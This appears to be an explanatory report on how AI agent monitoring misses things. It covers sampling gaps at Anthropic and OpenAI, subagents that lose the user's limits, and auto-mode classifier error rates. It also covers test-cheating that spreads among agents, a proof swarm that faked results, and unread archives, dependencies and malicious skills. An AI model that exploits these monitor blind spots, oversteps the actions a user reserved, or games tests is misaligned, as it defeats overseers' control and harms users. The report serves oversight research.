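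The security blog reports that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all occurred in traffic sampled at one of the lowest rates, 0.2%. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic learned only from a retrospective review that there had been three intrusions into real websites during an evaluation. If each intrusion took 100 requests, a 0.2% sample would have a 55% chance of missing all 300.

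### An incident outside the monitoring

Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's report describes a case in which offline monitors covered neither an agent nor its subagents. According to the security blog, an employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging the employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of queued or running jobs on the cluster.

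The missing transcripts prevented early detection, and Anthropic found out about the agents because of the deletion. It believes the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

No monitor read any transcript from this run, including the orchestrator's. The sampling rate p was zero for every call, so the chance of sampling at least one call, 1 − (1 − p)^n, was zero however many calls the agents made. A more thorough review of the monitored traffic would have made no difference, because that traffic included none of this run's calls.

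The incident shows how one gap in coverage can leave a whole tree of agents unmonitored. An average coverage figure hides such gaps. A company whose monitors read 95% of all calls may be missing one call in 20 from every run, or it may be missing all the calls of a few employees, including some who work on its most sensitive systems. The second is more dangerous because the unread calls include complete sequences of actions.

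It is also unclear how many similar runs have gone unnoticed. Owners eventually look for deleted jobs, but a subagent that copied data or changed a setting might have left no obvious sign.

Anthropic now has blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping their permission checks. At the time of the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters.

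### Later changes and outside reviews

Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which is close to what happened on the cluster. The wider monitoring probably closes some of the largest gaps, but usage could count as covered whether a monitor reads every step or one in 500.

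Outsiders have examined the system twice. In early 2026, David Rein, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had patched, and judged that none severely undermined the main claims in an earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August report describes the new vulnerabilities as less severe than the weaknesses the company already knew about. Mowshowitz at first found this reassuring, then pointed out that it implies Anthropic already knew of worse ones.

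An outside test of one developer's monitoring also found a fault that had left subagents' calls unmonitored, and the developer fixed it within a day.

METR's second review covered the August report itself. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because of the limits of the models' capabilities. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

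That last judgment matters to anyone relying on the published rates because METR had seen material that other readers had not. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal August report, so they did not test the later expansion. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company checked it.

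### OpenAI's coverage

OpenAI also uses a model to review the work of its internal agents and refer suspicious cases to people. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported that the system had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months, and that the latest version reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert.

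These numbers cover only what the monitor flagged. Fewer than one trajectory in 10,000 produced a moderate alert, which could mean that misbehaviour was rare or that the monitor missed much of it. Thirty minutes is long enough for an agent to finish a destructive action, so the review can limit later damage but can't be relied on to prevent the first harm.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic was outside its monitor's coverage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later three-week exercise at OpenAI, in July and August, by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One of their main aims was to estimate what fraction of agents' model use the monitor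 covered. They could read internal code, documentation and the monitor's prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

| What the figure describes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, sent through OpenAI's Responses API, that was eligible for monitoring | 75% to 94% |
| Traffic from internal Codex agents that was eligible for monitoring | 99.2% |
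| Eligible Codex traffic that the monitor probably missed, May to July 2026 | About 10% |
| Requests on which the monitor failed with an error | Less than 0.2% |

The Responses API is one interface that software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. "Eligible" traffic is traffic that OpenAI intended to reach a monitor, though some of it could still fail to arrive. The 10% loss occurred because the monitor skipped compaction, the steps in which an agent condensed its context (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). OpenAI's staff had found the problem before the exercise began and fixed it while the researchers were there.

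Together, the two Codex figures suggest that the monitor read roughly 89% (0.992 × 0.9) of internal Codex traffic during those months. This estimate is rough because the researchers stressed that the 10% was uncertain, as OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it. Still, 89% is well below 99.2%, so an organisation that reports coverage only for eligible traffic will overstate how much its monitor reads.

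The March figure may have been correct. It came from an earlier period, and it may have described the traffic in scope without subtracting what was lost before reaching the monitor. But a reader who saw only "less than 0.1%" would have had no reason to suspect a gap a hundred times larger a few months later.

The estimates exclude agents that ran on OpenAI's internal research inference service, a separate route to its models, and the researchers could not determine how many such agents there were. At the start of the exercise, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is trained on the results, although OpenAI told METR that it had monitored some of these runs between March and June.

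More encouragingly, the monitor received the full trajectory that the agent itself had seen, with a few minor exceptions. It could therefore check the agent's claims against tool results, avoiding the main weakness of a completion-only monitor. To cover subagents, it would also need each subagent's trajectory.

All of these estimates describe the system as it was on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it, and the exercise did not measure the new coverage.

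### What developers publish

Much less information is available about other companies. Researchers on a 2026 fellowship at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI policy, knew of no developers besides Anthropic and OpenAI that had published details of their offline monitoring. Google and Meta joined those two in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at misalignment risks from agents used inside AI companies. Such outside assessments are useful, but they don't give the public a coverage rate.

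GovAI researchers recommend that companies publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. Anthropic's list of rates comes fairly close, but readers also need to know how much traffic each category contains. A 0.2% rate matters far more if it applies to half of all agent activity than if it applies to a handful of requests.

The GovAI researchers also recommend testing the whole pipeline by feeding in synthetic transcripts of attacks and reporting how many reach a human reviewer. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag such transcripts, but that rate doesn't account for flagged transcripts that a later filter discards. Its figures on losses at the second stage partly fill this gap, but the full test would measure the share that survives every stage, including sampling. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had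 independently flagged. The GovAI researchers consider this weak evidence because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

Following either recommendation would show how well a monitor handles nested work only if the company broke down the results by depth. It could place the same synthetic attack in the transcripts of an orchestrator, a subagent, and an agent started by that subagent, then compare how often it reaches a reviewer from each depth. It could also publish the share of runs in which the monitor received every agent's transcript. For the 150-call run, that would distinguish a monitor that read all six transcripts from one that read only the first.

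## What gets lost when one agent hands work to another?

Even a monitor that receives every agent's transcript can misjudge a subagent if it reads the subagent's transcript alone. That transcript opens with the orchestrator's instruction instead of the user's request, so it may not show what the user wanted. The subagent then returns only a final message to the orchestrator, which may leave out how it did the work.

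Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), meaning the copies on their own machine. The orchestrator tells a subagent to delete every branch on the shared server that nobody has changed since June. The subagent does so and replies that it removed 14 stale branches. The deletion looks authorised to a monitor that reads only the subagent's transcript, because the orchestrator explicitly asked for it. The orchestrator can't tell from the reply whether the subagent checked for unfinished work first, or what else it changed.

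### How the user's limits disappear

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the loss between orchestrator and subagent the transitive delegation problem. The orchestrator passes on a partial description of the task, and the subagent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can confirm that the credential is valid, but not that the user agreed to the action. Subagents also tend to inherit more authority than they need, so one that only has to summarise a document may be able to edit it. An orchestrator could issue a narrower credential, limited to one task or a few minutes, but this helps only if the tool can interpret those limits.

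*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep a user's limits when nobody is attacking them. In each of its 600 office tasks, the user asks for some preparation and reserves certain actions for later approval. In one, the agents must prepare a batch of vendor payments without issuing any. The agents always had the tools to take the reserved actions. The researchers gave the same tasks to single agents, to networks of peers, and to hierarchies in which supervisors delegate to workers.

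| Arrangement (average of five models) | Tasks with a reserved action carried out | Tasks with all required steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peer networks | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchy, one level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Hierarchy, three levels of supervisors | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Hierarchies of agents finished more of the work, but they also did far more of what the user had ruled out. Xu and colleagues attribute these violations to supervisors restating the task. A model judge checked where the user's limit was weakened or dropped, and placed more than seven in ten of these losses at the first hand-off.

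Their own figures suggest that restatement is only part of the explanation. In the three-level hierarchy, Qwen3.7 Plus carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost limit in only 1.3%. So in at least 32% of tasks, an agent crossed a limit that the judge considered intact. In a human-labelled sample, the judge missed about one in six losses, too few to explain the gap. With GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, limits weakened or vanished in 44.7% of multi-agent runs, but the model carried out reserved actions in at most 1.5% of tasks under any arrangement.

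If the user's limit reached the subagent, a monitor could spot the violation in the subagent's transcript. If it didn't, the monitor would also need to see the user's request.

Mixed teams combined both weaknesses. When Sol led workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, hierarchies carried out reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% when Sol did everything. Many developers have a financial reason to build such teams, and a safety test of Sol alone would not reveal the problem.

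Xu and colleagues also compared two defences. One derived a policy from the user's original request and checked every pending call against it, regardless of which agent made the call. This reduced reserved actions in every model configuration and lowered completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The other passed a policy from agent to agent, and each agent could tighten but not loosen it. This stopped the reserved actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required, because the delegating agents could not foresee what later work would need. The benchmark used simulated office tools and did not test coding agents, so the percentages may not apply to them.

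However, a coding agent has already caused this kind of damage. Xu and colleagues recount that in July 2026 a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent running with full file-system access, which the user's request had not authorised.

### Which actions auto mode reviews

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design of auto mode as of March 2026, including how it handles hand-offs. Claude Code used to ask the user before most commands and edits, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides instead.

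By design, many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely because doing so changes nothing. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control. Users can approve other kinds of commands in advance, although auto mode suspends approvals broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The classifier reviews what remains, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of a subagent. File operations are so common that a large share of a typical agent's work probably bypasses the classifier.

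The classifier works in two stages. In stage one, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, stage two looks at the same material and reasons before answering. Most actions pass stage one, so Anthropic runs the longer reasoning only where it is likely to matter.

The classifier is supposed to judge an action's real effect, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents as well as the command that starts it. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. This is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

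When the classifier blocks an action, the agent sees the refusal and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over. The March version ended the run at that point if nobody was at the keyboard. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action but lets an unattended run continue.

### Checks at both ends of a hand-off

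Each subagent's actions pass through the same rules and classifier. That alone would not solve the problem in the branch example. Inside the subagent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the classifier would treat it as explicit permission to delete the branches on the server.

Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the delegated task before the subagent starts. The transcript then still contains the user's own words, and the instruction is still recognisable as the orchestrator's own. The classifier can compare the instruction with what the user wrote and block the delegation.

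The check at delegation and the checks inside the subagent can each catch some of what the other misses. If the orchestrator spells out a dangerous action, the classifier can catch it at delegation. A vague instruction such as "tidy up the repository" may pass, but it doesn't explicitly permit a mass deletion, so the checks inside the subagent can still block one. Trouble is more likely when an instruction is specific and looks harmless, such as "Cancel job 4182", which doesn't indicate to the classifier that the job belongs to someone else.

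A second hand-off is harder to check. In the 150-call run, one subagent starts another. If the same procedure repeats at each level, the classifier compares the new task with the orchestrator's instruction instead of the user's original request. The experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that the original request should be available at every level, but also that the first hand-off is the most important one to check.

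Restrictions can get lost for a similar reason. If the user says not to push code until they have reviewed it, the classifier will block a push. But Anthropic explains that the classifier finds such restrictions by rereading the transcript each time, so compaction can remove them. If the orchestrator didn't repeat the restriction, a subagent's transcript may never have contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything the user needs to guarantee. Deny rules are stored in the settings instead of the conversation, and they apply to subagents too.

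The check at return guards against prompt injection. A subagent with an acceptable task may read a web page or file containing hidden instructions and start to follow them. Before the orchestrator receives the result, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did and, in the current version, the subagent's final report. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, but with a security warning at the top.

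By the time a subagent reports back, it has already acted. A warning can stop the orchestrator from relying on the result, and may prompt it to restore a file from backup, but a warning can't retrieve data already sent to a stranger. Withholding the report wouldn't reverse the damage either, and the orchestrator would know less about what happened. Only earlier checks, at delegation and before each action, can prevent such damage.

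The warning also goes to another model, which might not act on it. Anthropic says subagents run in the background by default, so the orchestrator may have moved on to other work before the report arrives. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three finished pull requests in the morning. In a run like that, hours could pass before a person learned of a warning.

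Claude Code also lets agents send each other messages during a run, before the final report. The classifier now reviews each message before it is delivered.

### What the classifier does not read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed to it. Removing tool results keeps hostile text away from the classifier, since they are the usual route for prompt injection. The classifier often doesn't need tool results to recognise danger. If a file tells an agent to send its passwords to a website, the agent's attempt to send them is enough for the classifier to recognise the danger.

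When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier became worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that the shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested, because it couldn't see their requests.

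This is some of the clearest evidence that a monitor can do worse with more to read, but it applies only to deciding whether to allow an action. When checking a report, the classifier has the same weakness as Anthropic's completion-only monitor, because it has no tool results to compare with the subagent's claims. The check at return can therefore detect that a subagent did something dangerous, but it is poorly suited to detecting misdescribed results.

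Removing tool results also hides where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because removing the results protects against prompt injection.

Since March, Anthropic has restored some of the missing context without going through the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the Claude Code harness now checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. It also passes on whether the destination of a push is public or private. Because the harness gathers these facts, the agent has much less opportunity to slant them.

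### The March 2026 evaluation

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained ordinary tool calls by its own staff, which show how often auto mode interferes with normal work. The second contained a small number of real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained artificial attempts to send private data to an outsider (exfiltration).

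| Test set | Error measured | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed (false negatives) | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous actions allowed (false negatives) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two makes auto mode usable by cutting the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, though that rate can still add up over long runs. But it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that stage one correctly flagged.

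The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use but the least precise. It is about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat an instruction to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

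None of these results covers subagents separately, and Anthropic gave no separate figures for the checks at delegation and return. There is reason to expect the classifier to do worse inside a subagent, because it already tends to find consent where there is none, and an orchestrator's instruction can look like much better evidence of consent than anything the user wrote. The check at delegation may make up for this, but only a test of complete hand-offs would show by how much.

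### Newer results

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans and published further tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In one test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks while the researchers replaced a single approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests.

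This is good evidence that auto mode beats a bored person clicking "approve". The result isn't directly comparable with the March one, because these commands were obviously dangerous, while whether an action was overeager often depended on what the user had meant. The testers also knew the project wasn't theirs, which may have made them less cautious than an engineer protecting real work.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had studied some of the attacks while making the changes, but the improvement also held on a set Anthropic had never seen. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

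In a prompt injection test, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. This mostly reflects the models' own resistance rather than auto mode. Without auto mode, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, and at that rate 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes.

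The August figures don't separate subagents from other agents either.

### When the result passes but the method was forbidden

An orchestrator that receives only a finished result has to judge it by what it can observe, such as whether the tests pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this can fail badly when agents reward hack, meaning they exploit a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing special code to pass them, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

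In the main experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. The check therefore rejected honest, correct programs and accepted cheats.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and were not given the sentence. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

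To find out whether acceptance mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat under different labels. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied a solution they knew had failed an audit. Perhaps they took the label as permission and the code as a working method, in which case reversing the label would remove only the permission.

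Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code, one level below the test result. Even without a transcript of how the agents had worked, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them there then cheated too.

The timing of a warning also made a large difference. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the cheat was already labeled as accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid recommends that systems run hidden tests before they label any work as accepted, and that honest agents have a way to raise the alarm before then.

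An orchestrator that accepts a subagent's code because the tests pass is in much the same position as Vaid's automatic check. If a test is faulty, an honest subagent will report a failure, while a dishonest one will cheat to pass the test and report success. The orchestrator may then merge the cheat into the project, where it will look approved to later agents.

How often this would happen depends heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, found something similar in an informal test of two other Claude models. In 200 runs on a small project with a test that no honest fix could satisfy, no agent cheated to pass it. But in the 80 runs where the code contained an old, approved cheat, no agent removed it. An orchestrator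 reading the results might not learn that the cheat was there.

Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In the largest experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

Cheating has also spread without a researcher planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven statement trivially true. The theorem's text stayed the same, so the checker accepted the proof. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

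Contagion may not fully explain such cases. In another 2026 incident, agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees.

One of those experiments also found that losing information at a hand-off can help. When the same agent continued to a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the bad influence was lost with the old transcript. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) likewise reports that agents work together efficiently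 when they treat each other as tools, with defined inputs and outputs, and struggle more when they act as long-lived peers.

A developer who wants better oversight might do well to keep the hand-off narrow and send the subagent's full transcript to a separate monitor. An orchestrator that read the transcript itself could check the work more thoroughly, but it would also be exposed to any cheat the subagent had used.

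## What can a transcript leave out about files, attachments and generated code?

A monitor that receives the full transcript of every agent in a run can still miss much of what the run used and produced. When an agent attaches a file to an email, the transcript may include the file's name but not its contents. The transcript may also omit the programs that a command started. If an agent writes code that imports a package, the transcript contains the import line but not the package.

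### Attachments and archives

The 150-call run described above produced a spreadsheet with a document embedded in it. Suppose the document arrived as an email attachment, and a subagent inserted it into the spreadsheet without opening it. None of the six transcripts would contain the document's text. To read it, a monitor would have to open the spreadsheet, find the document and open that too.

Antivirus scanners already unpack files to check what is inside. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, looks inside archives, emails, PDFs and Office documents. If a Zip archive contains another archive, it unpacks both and checks the files they contain.

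The work can grow very quickly. If every container holds ten more, four levels of unpacking produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 items. Compressed files also take up more space once the scanner has expanded them, so a single file could fill the scanner's disk or keep it busy for hours while other files wait. The manual for ClamAV's *clamscan*, the scanner's command-line program, describes the limits as protection against denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Version 1.5.3 has these defaults:

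| Limit | Default |
|---|---|
| Levels of nested archives | 17 |
| Files taken from one container | 10,000 |
| Size of any one file | 100 MB |
| Total data scanned for one input file | 400 MB |
| Time for one scan | 120 seconds |

The scanner stops at the first limit it reaches. In the example with ten items per container, it would reach the limit of 10,000 files at the fourth level, so raising the 17-level limit would make no difference. The 400 MB total includes each container as well as its contents, so an uncompressed 1 MB archive with one 1 MB file inside counts as 2 MB.

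By default, ClamAV raises no alert when a file exceeds the size or depth limits, or when encryption prevents it from reading an archive or document. An administrator can turn on alerts for both. According to an older version of the program's help text, which appears in Snyder's *Adds missing clamscan --max-scantime documentation*, the scanner skips files over the limit and assumes they are clean. A monitor that stores only the scanner's verdict therefore can't tell a clean file from one the scanner only partly read.

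Trend Micro's documentation describes a scanner with a more informative response. An administrator can set a maximum compression ratio, such as 100 to 1. The scanner skips any file that expands by more than that and returns an error message, so the monitor at least receives notice that the file was not scanned.

Unopened archives also make coverage hard to calculate, because nobody knows how many files they add to the total. A monitor can still report how many archives it failed to open, and it needs a rule for handling them.

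Even a complete antivirus scan looks mainly for malware, so it could miss another customer's records in a spreadsheet that an agent sends to a customer. ClamAV has an optional module that looks for credit card and US social security numbers, but it is off by default. A monitor could unpack files as antivirus software does and pass the extracted text to a language model, which could compare it with what the user asked the agent to send.

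### Generated code and the packages it loads

Code reviewers usually start with the diff, the list of lines added, removed or changed. Transcripts often contain most of the diff, because coding agents usually edit files through tool calls. A monitor may still not read the edits when the agent makes them. For example, Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without checking them, and examines a script only when the agent runs it.

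The diff is often a small part of the code that will run. A project's manifest file lists its direct dependencies, the packages it needs. Those packages need others, which are the project's indirect dependencies. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) gives the example of a Python project that declares only pandas, a data analysis package. The installer adds five more packages that pandas requires.

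Vangala and Malik measured how well coding agents account for these packages. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 small programming tasks in each of four languages. Each agent had to write a program and its manifest, and had up to ten rounds to repair the program if it failed in a clean container. The researchers then compared the packages in the first manifest with those the installer had added by the end, and with those the program loaded during a test run.

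| Language | Installed packages for each one declared | Declared packages that loaded | Loaded packages that the agent had declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 11.4 | 41% | 26% |
| Java | 4.0 | 94% | 65% |
| Python | 2.1 | 94% | 71% |

All the figures are averages across projects that eventually ran. The agents' manifests were this poor even though the prompt told them to list every direct and indirect package with its exact version. A less careful prompt would probably produce worse ones.

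The JavaScript averages hide large differences between agents. In Claude Code's projects, 93% of the declared packages loaded, compared with 4% in Gemini's. The C++ results are weak evidence about the agents because the tracing method can't detect libraries that the compiler copies directly into a program.

A monitor that checks only the manifest in the transcript will miss many of the packages that run, and may flag others that never load. The list of installed packages is a better starting point, and a package manager can produce it without help from the agent.

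That list also needs a fresh check for each project. When Claude Code attempted the same tasks three times, across 183 combinations of task and language, it never declared the same set of packages in all three attempts. A security team that approves the packages in one version therefore can't assume that the approval covers the next. Claude Code also often added packages it didn't need. It declared at least one outside package about 92% of the time on tasks that the researchers judged possible with the language's built-in library alone.

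Indirect dependencies are just as common in software that people write. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examined 50 popular projects from each of ten package collections. Java projects from Maven Central averaged 5.4 direct and 74.9 indirect dependencies. JavaScript projects from npm averaged 30.9 and 52.8, and Python projects from PyPI averaged 4.2 and 6.1.

Java has the most indirect dependencies per direct dependency in Arafat's data, while JavaScript has the largest expansion in the agents' projects. This is probably partly because Arafat counted JavaScript development tools as direct dependencies, whereas Vangala and Malik left them out. The samples also differ, since Arafat studied popular packages and Vangala and Malik studied small programs written for a benchmark. A monitoring team therefore can't use a single multiplier to work out how much code an import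 line brings in.

The counting method can matter even more than the language. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports an average of 129.6 indirect dependencies across 378,573 Python packages, over 20 times Arafat's figure for Python. The paper counts a package every time it appears in the dependency tree, which helps explain the gap. The number of distinct packages is more useful to a reviewer, who needs to read each version only once.

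Problems in indirect dependencies are common. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) examined about 4.1 million releases of Java packages. About 1% had a known vulnerability of their own, and another 46.8% depended, directly or indirectly, on a release that had one. Many of those dependent releases may never use the vulnerable code, so the share that an attacker could exploit may be smaller.

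The script in the 150-call run imports three packages. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning project that also declared three packages. It needed a fourth that the agent had forgotten, and it loaded 52 when it ran. If the script is similar, its import lines will give a monitor the names of three out of 52 packages and none of their code.

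### When the released package differs from its source

A package's public source code may not show everything the package contains. In 2024, investigators found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool common on Linux systems. The backdoor could bypass a remote-access program's login checks. The project's release archive differed from the source code in its public repository, so people who reviewed the repository hadn't seen everything that users installed. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the case among past compromises that resemble the threat to agents' tools.

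An agent's transcript would have been little help with such a package. It might have contained the install command, the version number and a success message, all accurate. To examine what the agent installed, a monitor has to open the installed files or compare them with a copy built independently from the source.

### Skills: instructions that come with scripts

Agents can also install add-ons called skills. A skill has a main instruction file, SKILL.md, and may include scripts and reference documents. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. The agent first loads a short description, then reads the full instructions if the skill suits the task, and runs the scripts only when it needs them.

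This saves space in the agent's context but keeps many of the skill's files out of the transcript. If the agent runs a script without opening it, the transcript contains the command and the output but not the code. Of the 163 skills in the research library *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), 105 have files in a scripts folder. These folders contain 651 files in total, although some are supporting files and not programs. Only three skills consist of a single instruction file.

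A reviewer has to read a skill's instructions and scripts together. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) explains that the scripts define what the skill can do, while the instructions tell the agent when to do it and with what data. A script that uploads a file could be useful for publishing a finished report but harmful if the instructions tell the agent to upload private records. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) adds that the instructions can trigger risky behaviour even if the agent runs none of the skill's scripts.

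Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, inspected whole skills on a large scale. They collected 98,380 from two public registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps:

| Step | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Search the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns | 4,287 |
| Run those skills in isolated containers and record what they do | 762 |
| Review the recorded behaviour and the code by hand | 157 confirmed as malicious |

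The researchers used fixed rules to search the scripts, and added a language model for the instructions because their wording varied so much. In the second step, they put fake passwords and keys in each container and watched for attempts to send them elsewhere. They ran each skill several times with different inputs. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

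Fewer than 4% of the skills that matched a suspicious pattern turned out to be malicious. The pattern search was still useful because it spared the researchers from running another 94,093 skills, but they don't know how many of those were malicious. Some of the 3,525 skills that did nothing suspicious in the containers may also have needed a different input or more than the 60 seconds available. The 157 malicious skills found are therefore a minimum. The number of attackers behind them is smaller, since one actor was responsible for 54% of the skills.

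An earlier scan by Liu, Wang and colleagues found a much higher rate, with at least one potential vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. They counted careless practices, such as failing to specify an exact package version, as well as deliberate attacks. The odds of finding a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high in skills with scripts as in skills with only instructions. Scripts can do more damage, but they also give a scanner more material to flag, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from real danger.

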